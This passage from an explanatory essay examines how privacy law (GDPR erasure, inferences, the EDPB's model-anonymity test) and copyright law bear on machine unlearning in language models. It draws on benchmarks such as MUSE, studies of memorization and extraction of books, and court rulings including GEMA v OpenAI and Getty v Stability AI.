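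In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint over ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI had by then updated its model to correct the claim. Noyb argued that the false information might still persist where users could not see it, and asked the regulator to order its deletion. Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint as of October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

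Alkhatib and colleagues concede that guarantees about outputs may not satisfy a law that forbids the use of personal data. They reply that people want unlearning for many reasons other than complying with European law, and that other researchers should continue to study what can be learned from the parameters. Yoon and colleagues, who hold the opposing view, agree that hiding information is often enough when the only aim is to control what users see. The two groups still disagree about which aim should be called "unlearning", but both would accept that a filter doesn't stop a company from using the patient's records.

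## Does a person's right to erasure reach inferences about them?

Even after retraining or filtering, a user who knows that Paul is Nora's brother can read his biography and guess that she grew up in Tarnmouth. Data protection law often leaves people with ways to learn an erased fact. This partly supports the view that privacy standards can allow such guesses because the facts about Paul are public and nobody can forbid people to reason from them. But the law doesn't treat a fact as harmless just because someone could work it out from public sources.

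### What Article 17 covers

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organization to erase their personal data on any of six grounds, such as when they withdraw consent. The organization can still refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty, public health, a legal claim, or research that erasure would seriously impair.

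The article applies to personal data and doesn't mention inferences. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. "Nora grew up in Tarnmouth" is information about Nora. "Nora is Paul's sister" is information about both of them, so the company would have to weigh her interests against his. Nora would struggle to have "Paul grew up in Tarnmouth" erased, because it is information about Paul, the right covers a person's own data, and voters have an interest in a politician's background.

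Article 17 therefore demands less than the strict rule, under which a developer might delete Paul's home town because that was the easiest way to block the deduction. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, relies on broader language in the GDPR's preamble about erasing "any links to, or copies or replications of" the data. But that passage concerns an organization that has made data public and must tell other organizations that hold the data about the erasure request. It extends erasure to other places where the same data appear. Paul's biography never contained Nora's home town, so it is neither a link to the deleted fact nor a copy of it.

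### Search results that leave the source online

In the best-known erasure case, *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's highest court held that a search engine may have to drop links from the results for a person's name even if the pages themselves are lawful and stay online. The case concerned two notices that the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed in 1998 about a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to them, and he complained to Spain's data protection authority. The authority took no action against the newspaper, which had printed the notices lawfully, but told Google to remove the links.

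Anyone could still read the notices in the newspaper's archive, or find them by searching for something other than his name. In its 2019 ruling on delisting, *Google v CNIL*, the court held that EU law let Google keep such links in its versions for countries outside the EU. If the same approach applied to chatbots, a company would have to withhold Tarnmouth from people who ask about Nora by name, but its chatbot could still answer questions about Paul.

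The court's reasoning in *Google Spain* is less favorable to the company. The judges were concerned that a search for a name gives any user a structured overview of someone's life, drawn from facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. That concern applies even when each fact is public. A language model can also connect facts from different pages and state a conclusion that appears on none of them. The fact that Paul's biography is public therefore doesn't answer Nora's complaint.

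Whether a chatbot is legally like a search engine remains unsettled. In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026). That act sets duties for online services and is separate from data protection law, so the classification doesn't give Nora a right to have an answer delisted.

### Facts that reveal other facts

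The same court has gone further when someone can deduce a sensitive fact. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The authorities published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about certain subjects, including health, religion and sexual orientation. The declarations did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could usually guess it from the partner's name.

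The court held that the extra protection also covers data that reveal such a fact "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". It considered publishing the partner's name unnecessary for fighting corruption, and suggested that the register could refer to a "spouse" or "partner" without naming anyone. In the strict view's terms, leaving out the name removes a supporting fact so that readers can't deduce the sensitive one.

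In 2024 the court applied similar reasoning to orders placed with an online pharmacy. It held that the orders were health data even though the pharmacy could infer only with some probability that the medicine was for the customer. An inference therefore doesn't have to be certain for the law to protect it.

These rulings are the strongest legal argument against tolerating inferences from public facts, but they determine when an organization may collect or publish data, and neither concerned a request to erase anything. They also cover only sensitive categories of data. A home town isn't one of them, so the rulings would help Nora only if her town revealed something sensitive, for instance because nearly everyone there belonged to one religious community.

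California's privacy law lists inferences among the kinds of personal information it covers. As Bogen and colleagues explain, the state's regulators consider an inference personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of someone. Under a 2022 opinion by the state's attorney general, a company must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks, even if it drew them from public records. A later amendment clarified that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it.

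California's right to deletion is narrower than its right to know. The statute lets consumers have a business delete information it has collected "from the consumer", which doesn't naturally describe a conclusion the business reached by itself. A Californian might therefore learn that a company has labeled her as likely to be ill and still have trouble getting the label deleted.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law has a similar weakness because it gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are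 an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and how reliable the data and methods are. The person could then challenge the inference.

This right would help someone whose insurer guesses that she is ill, because the insurer would have to justify the guess. It would help Nora less, because a general chatbot answers millions of unrelated questions, and its developer can't justify each inference in advance without knowing why the user wants it. The proposal also restricts how companies use inferences, but doesn't require them to remove a model's ability to make inferences.

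### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model contains no personal data, Article 17 doesn't apply to it, so Nora's right to have a model changed depends on whether the model is anonymous. In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked for guidance on this from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the claim that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and sets a test with two conditions:

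1. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
2. It must be very unlikely that anyone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant", and both conditions must hold for every person whose data trained the model. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model, taking into account the other information they could get, the time and money needed, and the available technology. They should expect more thorough testing of a model open to the public than of one that only a company's employees can use. Resisting known attacks doesn't prove that a model would resist others.

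The opinion also relies on three older criteria for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. If Paul's biography mentions that he has one sister who teaches in the capital, a user can single Nora out without her name, link her to a school's staff page, and infer that she grew up in Tarnmouth. If data fail any of these criteria, regulators should examine the risk of identification closely. The EDPB expects most models to need this examination.

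Inferences count under this test even when they are wrong. The EDPB notes that someone may obtain accurate or inaccurate personal data from the statistical relationships represented in a model's parameters. A filter can help a developer meet the second condition by making personal data harder to get through queries, but it can't satisfy the first, because regulators must also consider people with direct access to the model.

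Anonymity is therefore a stricter standard than erasure. Suppose a model's training data include a million people, and a thousand of them ask for erasure. The company can honor every request and still have a model that isn't anonymous, because it might reveal something about one of the other 999,000. The GDPR still applies to a model that fails the anonymity test, so people can exercise their rights over the data in it, but failing doesn't make the model illegal.

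If a company trains a model unlawfully but later makes it truly anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation and that the earlier breach shouldn't make later use unlawful. The company could then keep much of the benefit of the unlawful training.

The test has a gap because it protects only people whose data trained the model. If a developer removes the documents about Nora and Tarnmouth from the training data but keeps a biography of Paul that mentions her, the test still covers Nora, and an inference about her home town counts against the model's anonymity. If the developer removes every mention of her, a user who supplies her name and her relationship to Paul might get the same inference, but it would no longer count against the model's anonymity because the test would no longer cover her.

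### A diagnosis from other people's records

The health example from Bogen and colleagues falls into this gap. The developer has correctly deleted a woman's records, but the model can still infer something about her health by combining what it learned from similar people's records with details in a user's prompt.

To decide whether the law covers this inference, we have to distinguish three things. The model's *capacity to infer* comes from patterns in the other people's records, such as a high rate of lung disease among workers at one factory. The *stated guess* is the answer the user receives, such as that she has a 30% chance of lung disease. If the user or the company then saves that figure under her name, it becomes a *stored inference*.

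A stored inference is the easiest case. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments as well as facts, so a company's saved estimate of someone's health is her personal data. She can ask the company to erase it if one of the grounds in Article 17 applies. Bogen and colleagues agree that protecting privacy may require deleting such a record.

The right to erasure is much harder to apply to the model's capacity to make the inference. The pattern describes the factory's workers as a group and exists whether or not she was in the data. Erasing it would mean removing the records of people who may have consented to their use, and perhaps losing a fact that doctors need. Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be more appropriate.

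The stated guess lies between the two. The pattern wasn't about her, but the user's question identifies her and the answer applies the pattern to her. According to the EDPB, the GDPR covers personal data a company collects while running a model, even if the model itself is anonymous. The company would therefore need a legal basis for processing her details and producing the answer, although it had done nothing wrong by keeping the other records. The table compares what the four views would require.

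| | Stored inference | Capacity to infer | Stated guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Delete it | Remove enough knowledge to block the deduction | Prevent it if the model's own knowledge suffices |
| Counterfactual rule | Delete it if it came from her records | Keep what a retrained model would have | Allow the answer a retrained model would give |
| Rule set by purpose | Delete it | Keep patterns across the population | Withhold it if it singles her out |
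| Regulation of outputs | Keep it from users, and delete it if the law requires | Keep it | Withhold it |

The strict rule barely applies here, because it concerns what the model can deduce by itself, and the user supplied the details that point to her. The counterfactual rule would let the model give the 30% figure to an insurer. The differential-privacy argument justifies letting the developer learn such a pattern, but not letting a company apply it to a particular person who has objected.

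European law comes closest to the rule set by purpose. It lets the developer keep the pattern but gives the woman rights over conclusions about her. This is sensible because those conclusions could hurt her, while the pattern is valuable to others.

Withholding the conclusion is difficult, however, because a user can leave out the woman's name and ask about a 52-year-old welder on a certain street, a description that may fit only one person. The chatbot can't easily tell whether the welder is real or whether the question comes from an insurer, a doctor or the woman herself. Refusing all such questions would deny many people useful medical information.

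Hutson and colleagues think unlearning can satisfy the letter of privacy law but not its spirit. They argue that even a model that behaves as if it had never had the deleted data may contain "latent traces" that affect what it generates about the person. Their argument combines two different problems. An approximate method may leave traces of the person's records in the model, and a better method could remove them. But if the model matches one retrained without those records, anything it can still generate about the person comes from other data or from the user, and further unlearning of the records would not help.

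With both problems in mind, they propose that companies use the most reliable deletion methods when the law requires erasure, add filters for everyday use, and match the remedy to the seriousness of the harm. They also note that erasing data from one model does not change smaller models that a developer has already trained to imitate it. A company could honor the woman's request in its main model while a smaller model it had trained earlier, now part of another product, still reflected her records.

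### Traits inferred from ordinary writing

A model may not need records about similar people to infer facts about a person if it has something the person wrote. *Beyond Memorization* tested this by having language models guess attributes such as age, income, occupation and location from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right about 95% of the time. It worked about 240 times faster than human investigators, at roughly a hundredth of the cost.

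In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. This way of turning at an intersection is closely associated with Melbourne, so the model can guess the city even though the writer never names it. To prevent this by deleting training data, the developer would have to remove a fact about Melbourne's traffic rules.

The EDPB cites *Beyond Memorization* among its evidence that people may be able to infer information from models in realistic situations. But the experiment doesn't fit the EDPB's test very well, because the models drew their conclusions from text in the prompt and could do the same for someone whose data was never in the training set. Making a model anonymous won't prevent this kind of inference, so regulators who want to prevent it will have to regulate how companies and users apply models to people's writing.

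The experiment also suggests that inferences from public facts can be harmful even if anyone could make them. An investigator could always have searched Nora's posts for clues, but it would have taken hours, and few people would have bothered. Someone with a language model can do it for thousands of people in an afternoon. This difference matters under the EDPB's test, which covers the time and money needed to identify someone. As models get cheaper and better at reasoning, methods that once seemed unlikely become "reasonably likely to be used", so a model that counts as anonymous now may not a year later.

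### Public figures and private people

The law gives Paul less control over his information than Nora has over hers. In *Google Spain* the court held that a person's privacy normally outweighs the public's interest in finding information by searching for their name, but may not if the person has a role in public life. France's regulator applies the same idea to language models. Nora is still a private person even though her brother holds office.

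Paul's information may also be harder to remove for technical reasons. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied whether facts with many connections survive unlearning better than isolated ones. They built networks of people, places and events from the Harry Potter books and from Wikipedia articles about US senators, linking any two that the text mentioned together. They scored each question by how closely the names in it were connected to the network's central figures.

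The researchers tested two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters: the replacement method from *Who's Harry Potter?*, which trains a model to give generic answers, and a version of gradient ascent that is also meant to keep the model's other answers unchanged. Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer a question correctly if the names in it were better connected, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After the replacement method, the correlations were weaker but still positive, between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent, they were negative, between -0.14 and -0.25, so the models were less likely to answer correctly when the names were better connected.

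To test whether the connections caused this, Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected people and things while asking for the same fact. For instance, they replaced "the legislation" with the name of the bill. The table shows the average share of correct answers before and after the rewriting.

| Change to the question | Replacement method | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
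| Better-connected names | 11% to 69% | 13% to 4% |
| Less-connected names | 74% to 12% | 37% to 62% |

Naming the bill also gives the model a clue, which could explain some of the increase under the replacement method but not why the same change reduced correct answers after gradient ascent. Questions in which the user claimed some authority complicate the pattern. They had the best-connected names on average, yet after gradient ascent all four models answered them correctly more often than plain questions, for both senators and Harry Potter.

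Shah and colleagues conclude that a public figure's information is harder to remove cleanly than a private person's. Their evidence supports this only for the replacement method, and only indirectly, because all the senators were public figures and the study never compared them with private people. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* found that information about records with rare details can leak more than average, which suggests that obscurity doesn't protect people like Nora.

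The choice of method can make a large difference. The largest model answered 55.5% of the questions about senators correctly before unlearning, 50.6% after the replacement method and 29.4% after gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also made the model more likely to invent an answer when the question had well-connected names. If a politician asked a company to remove a true fact, the model might then state a false one. These models are old and small, but the risk matters because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate.

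### False answers and the definition of personal data

A wrong inference can hurt someone as much as a right one. ChatGPT's false story that described the Norwegian man as a murderer made him identifiable by including his full name and details that resembled his real life. His complaint may help settle whether such inventions are personal data. Jansen argues that the answer depends on whether the output appears to be fact or fiction. By that test, a confident statement that Nora grew up in Tarnmouth would be personal data even if she grew up elsewhere, but a short story about an imaginary Nora would not.

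Lawmakers may change the definition of personal data, on which all of this depends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under one of these changes, whether information is personal data for an organization would depend on whether that organization could identify the person, not on whether somebody else could.

In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had objected to the Commission's change. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council does want new rules, with safeguards,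 on using sensitive data to train AI models. In *AI* (2026), noyb condemns the Council's text for creating "massive loopholes for AI".

The change isn't law yet. The Council has a position, but when White was writing, the European Parliament still had to agree on its own before negotiations could begin. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's campaign website, *Data Privacy Ranking*. On November 19, a coalition was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simpler rules, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

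The Commission's proposed definition would matter most for people whom a model identifies only through a combination of facts. Suppose an article in the training data describes the illness of "the councilor's sister" without naming her or the councilor. The developer may have no practical way to identify the sister, Nora, but her neighbors would recognize her immediately. Under the current definition, she can argue that the article is her personal data because other people can identify her. Under the proposed definition, the developer could reply that the article isn't personal data in its hands, and that she has no right to have it erased.

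## Does copyright reach beyond the wording of a work?

On the purpose-based view, copyright covers only the novelist's expression, so she has less control over the facts in her book than Nora has over facts about herself. That view works well for biographies and histories. It is less reliable for novels, because US courts sometimes treat invented people and events as expression that the author owns.

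### Facts and ideas that anyone may use

US copyright law protects how an author expresses something. Under Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, that protection doesn't extend to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", no matter how original the book containing it is.

Facts are also free to copy, as the Supreme Court explained in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Feist, a publisher of telephone directories, had copied about 1,300 listings from a local phone company's directory. The Court allowed this because nobody creates the fact that a person has a certain phone number, and collecting such facts doesn't make someone their author. A compiler can hold copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but an alphabetical list of a town's residents isn't original.

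Copyright does not protect theories about facts either. A. A. Hoehling wrote a book arguing that a crew member had sabotaged the airship *Hindenburg*, and Universal later made a film with the same plot. A federal appeals court held in 1980 that a filmmaker may use a historian's interpretation as freely as the events themselves.

Even fiction has elements that anyone may take. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand compared a play and a film, both about feuding Jewish and Irish families whose children marry. Hand found that the film had borrowed only the theme and some stock characters, which the playwright didn't own.

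For nonfiction, then, copyright doesn't support the strict rule. It restricts certain acts, such as reproducing, adapting and distributing a work, but it doesn't restrict deducing one fact from another.

### Copying a story without its sentences

Copyright covers more than a work's wording. A French translation of an English novel has almost no words in common with the original, but a publisher needs the copyright owner's permission to sell it. Translations are *derivative works*, a legal category that also includes film versions and many sequels.

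Hand made the same point in the 1930 case, writing that if copyright covered only the literal text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". He imagined describing a play in more and more general terms, from the full script down to a bare statement of its subject. At some point the description contains only ideas and none of the playwright's expression, but Hand thought nobody could fix that point in advance.

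Courts now ask whether two works are *substantially similar* in their protected expression. According to Bogen and colleagues, the common tests are subjective, and no simple formula works across works and genres. In a 1993 case, a guidebook retold eight episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in great detail. A federal appeals court held that the guidebook infringed copyright, both because it repeated some of the dialogue and because it followed the plots so closely.

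Copyright can also protect a character in its own right if the character is distinctive enough. In 2015 another appeals court extended this protection to the Batmobile, Batman's car, which has a recognizable set of traits from one story to the next. A narrator described only as sad and living by the sea would probably not qualify.

*Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998) is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that copyright protects only a work's wording. Carol had published *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. It argued that the book only reported facts about the show, such as what a character does at a piano recital. The appeals court held that an actor's name or the location of the set would be a fact, but that what happens at the recital was "fictitious expression" because the show's writers had invented it. The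 court also rejected a defense of *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism.

The decision doesn't make every sentence about a fictional character an infringement. Carol sold hundreds of questions drawn from nearly every episode that had aired, and the court considered them together. A fan who answers one of them in conversation takes almost nothing. This poses a problem for any consistency standard, because such standards classify each fact separately as one to remove or keep, while the result in *Castle Rock* depended on how many invented facts the publisher took and what it did with them.

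### Five things a model might write about the novel

Suppose the novelist's narrator has been lying about her brother's death, and a model can still write about the book in five ways. The table shows how US law would likely treat each one.

| What the model writes | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A page of the novel, word for word | Protected | It copies her expression directly |
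| A new sequel with the same narrator | Probably protected | She controls adaptations of her characters and story |
| A detailed retelling in new words | Disputed | It depends on the level of detail and the use |
| The names of a character's parents | Probably free | One answer takes very little |
| A review that reveals the lie | Probably free | Critics may discuss a plot |

Even a short extract, such as a page of a novel, can infringe copyright. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of some 200,000 words. The Court ruled this way because the magazine had taken the most interesting passages and spoiled another magazine's deal to print them first. A critic who quotes a page of a novel to analyze it would have a better defense.

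In 2009 J. D. Salinger sued over an unauthorized novel about a 76-year-old Holden Caulfield, the hero of *The Catcher in the Rye*. An appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had used the wrong test for banning the book, but it agreed that Salinger would probably win on infringement. Parody can change the outcome. In 2001 another appeals court lifted a ban on *The Wind Done Gone*, which retells *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of a woman born into slavery, because it was probably fair use.

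Whether copyright covers a retelling is disputed because retellings range from a paragraph on the back cover, which helps to sell the novel, to a fifty-page synopsis, which someone may read instead of buying it. Quantity also matters for answers about who a character's parents are. One answer is probably harmless, but a company that used the model to generate and sell a quiz book about the novel would be in much the same position as Carol.

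The novelist's copyright doesn't cover a newspaper's review of the novel. But if the model repeats that review word for word, it copies the reviewer's expression, and the reviewer could make a separate removal request.

Deleting the novel from the training data may stop the model from reproducing the page, but it won't reliably prevent the model from writing the sequel. The model can still learn about the narrator from reviews and the reader's page, and how novels work from thousands of others. The strict rule would also require removing the reviews, which the novelist has no right to demand. The counterfactual rule would allow any sequel that a retrained model could write, although a court might still find that the sequel infringes copyright.

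A filter would have to detect the narrator under a new name while letting parodies through. Bogen and colleagues write that no existing measure of similarity can identify which works a court would find substantially similar. Copying a single feature, such as a color scheme, may matter for one work and not another. They add that whether a use is fair often depends on what the user does with the output, which is information a model usually can't get. Someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse is unlikely to face liability for keeping it private but might for printing it on T-shirts.

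### What unlearning tests ask for

Most unlearning tests make fewer distinctions than the table does. *MUSE*, the 2024 benchmark that uses the Harry Potter novels, has six criteria. Three concern the person who requests removal: the model shouldn't repeat the text, answer questions about its content or reveal that it was trained on the text. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to keep its other knowledge and handle both large requests and several requests in a row.

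In the other half of *MUSE*, which uses BBC news articles, the ban on answering questions is much broader than copyright. One question is about what post the politician Stuart McDonald has taken up, and the answer is treasurer of the Scottish National Party. A model loses marks if it still gives that answer after unlearning, even though no news organization could own the fact under *Feist*.

The ban is easier to defend for the novels. One question is what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer, "There's more in the frying pan", is a line of dialogue. After *Castle Rock*, a lawyer could argue that all such details are expression, though reciting six words would hardly infringe copyright. But a test that counts each correct answer as a failure doesn't distinguish between one detail and a whole book of them. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, want the model to keep answering such questions.

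An author who plans to sue may want traces of a model's training on her book to remain detectable, because they could help her prove that the developer copied it. A patient has more reason to want such traces removed, since being included in a set of medical records may reveal an illness.

*MUSE* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the novels and a fan-written encyclopedia, then tried eight ways of removing the novels. The table shows some of the results, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the model's words match the original text or the right answer.

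| Model | Text of the novels | Questions on the novels | Questions on the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| NPO, with further training on the encyclopedia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, kept close to the original model on the encyclopedia | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

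The last method fails by the standard of *MUSE*, because the model still answers questions about the novels nearly as well as before. Yet it comes closest to what a novelist could demand if copyright covered only her wording. It reduced recitation almost to the level of the retrained model and preserved nearly all the knowledge from the encyclopedia. The version of NPO that scored zero on both tests of the novels lost about two-thirds of its encyclopedia score. A model with an average score of 18 could still recite a few pages perfectly, so a developer would have to look for those separately.

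The original Harry Potter experiment was also meant to remove more than copyright requires, including the model's familiarity with the series as well as its ability to quote the books. *MUSE* cites a later evaluation which found that this familiarity fell but remained above that of a retrained model.

*MUSE* found poor results on the developer's criteria. Performance on the material to keep dropped as the researchers enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and dropped again as they made four removal requests in succession. The models and methods are old, so these figures describe the field in 2024 and not what a developer could do today.

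*MUSE* also assumes that the encyclopedia is safe to keep. In 2008 a New York judge blocked publication of a similar work, a print version of the fan website *The Harry Potter Lexicon*. The judge accepted that reference guides to fiction are useful and held that this one wasn't a derivative work, but found that it copied too much of J. K. Rowling's language to be fair use. A retention list can therefore contain some of the expression that the novelist wants removed.

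Tests that only match words have the opposite weakness, because a model could pass them and still retell the novel scene by scene. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) checked whether model-written stories reproduced the events and characters of existing fiction as well as its text. Word-for-word copying rose from 0.2% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 10.5% in the 70-billion-parameter version, while copying of events or characters rose from 2.3% to 6.9%. Methods that blocked copied wording during generation did little to reduce copying of events or characters. Shared events don't always infringe copyright, since many are stock situations, but a developer who measures only wording will miss the cases that do.

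### How much of a book a model can recite

Before a developer removes a novel's wording from a model, it helps to know whether the model has memorized any of it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 200 books to test 14 models that anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved 10 characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book.

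The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%, which is far higher than chance alone would produce. In a novel published after the models' training, the only passages they found above the threshold were the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

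They then worked out how much of each book lay within at least one such passage. For most books on most models, almost none of the text did, but for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel and 49% of *The Alchemist* did. The table shows how much text the same model could continue at higher probabilities.

| Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
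| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Cooper and colleagues also got the model to generate nearly the whole Harry Potter novel from the first few words of its opening line. The generated text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. But the model had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection of books it trained on, so we can infer very little about any particular author's work from an average.

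A model may also retain text that an extraction test fails to recover. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A developer who tested only short prompts after unlearning might conclude that the book was gone when most of it remained.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) still obtained long, nearly exact passages of copyrighted novels from several of them. In most of their experiments, however, they recovered 10% of the book or less.

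These measurements require long matches because short ones can mislead. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training. The study gave a model detailed summaries of a book's passages, asked it to expand each one 100 times in the author's style, and counted every match of five or more words. Cooper points out that a phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by coincidence, especially if the summary mentions cups and a table. Researchers usually require matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In 24 of the study's 243 results, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though the model never produced more than 20 matching words in a row from the passage it was expanding.

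Cooper's objection is about evidence of memorization, whereas a court would consider whether the two texts are substantially similar. Prose that follows a novel's scenes in order may meet that test even if no run of 37 words matches. But in that experiment the user supplied the scenes. The model could write such prose from the scenes of a book it was never trained on, so unlearning would not prevent it.

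Cooper also distinguishes memorization from *market substitution*, where people use a copy instead of buying the original. The matching phrases in the study were scattered among other text, and nobody could put them in order without owning the book. One prompt that yields a chapter is more likely to reduce a novelist's sales than thousands that yield fragments.

### When the model itself may be a copy

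A filter can stop a model from reciting a chapter, but whether that is enough depends on whether the chapter, as encoded in the model's parameters, legally counts as a copy. Courts in Germany and Britain answered that question differently within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the German case, GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI because its models could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. On November 11 a Munich court largely ruled for GEMA. As Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court held that OpenAI reproduced the lyrics both in the model and when the model delivered them to a user. An exception in German law for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections, covered copying the lyrics to prepare the training data but not training the model itself.

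According to the law firm CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics exist in OpenAI's models only as probabilities spread across many parameters. It was enough that the model could reproduce them in recognizable form. GEMA didn't need to show how the model stored them. IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, notes that the response to a request as simple as asking for the chorus of the song "Atemlos" was sufficient evidence.

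If this reasoning stands, suppression doesn't end the infringement, because the lyrics are still in the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. OpenAI would therefore have to remove them from the model, obtain a license or keep the model off German servers. But suppression might make such a case harder to win, because if simple prompts no longer produced the lyrics, GEMA would need another way to prove that the model contained them.

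The ruling doesn't extend copyright beyond the wording of the songs. It concerns where that wording is stored, and by its reasoning a model that contained only a description of what "Atemlos" is about would not have infringed. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion trained on millions of Getty's photographs. On November 4 the High Court held that the model wasn't an "infringing copy" under British law, because its parameters had never stored or reproduced the photographs. The court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the London and Munich rulings as sharply opposed, but they also rest on different findings of fact, since the Munich court found that OpenAI's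 models had memorized the lyrics. Memorization varies so much between books that one model could contain a copy of one novel and none of another.

Getty had dropped its claim about the model's outputs before the judgment, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts at issue. This suppression had already given Getty most of what it could have won with that claim. In the London court's view, a developer whose model hasn't memorized a work has nothing to remove from the parameters on copyright grounds, though it may still have to control the model's outputs.

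American courts have mostly considered training and outputs, not the model's parameters. In June 2025, two judges in California held that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases lacked compelling evidence that the model could output their books. One plaintiff was Richard Kadrey, and Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of his novel *Sandman Slim* from any model they tested. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not analyze whether the parameters are a copy of the books.

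Cooper and colleagues argue that a model like Llama 3.1 could be a derivative work of a book it has memorized, though US courts have so far been unreceptive. If a court agreed, it could award damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies. Fair use might still protect a company that keeps such a model on its own servers and prevents it from reproducing the book. The defense is harder for a company that publishes the model, since every download would distribute another copy. That company may therefore have to remove memorized wording before publishing the model.

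A US ruling of September 2026 is a problem for anyone who judges infringement only by outputs. ROSS Intelligence built a search tool that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, many of which took their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a federal appeals court held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

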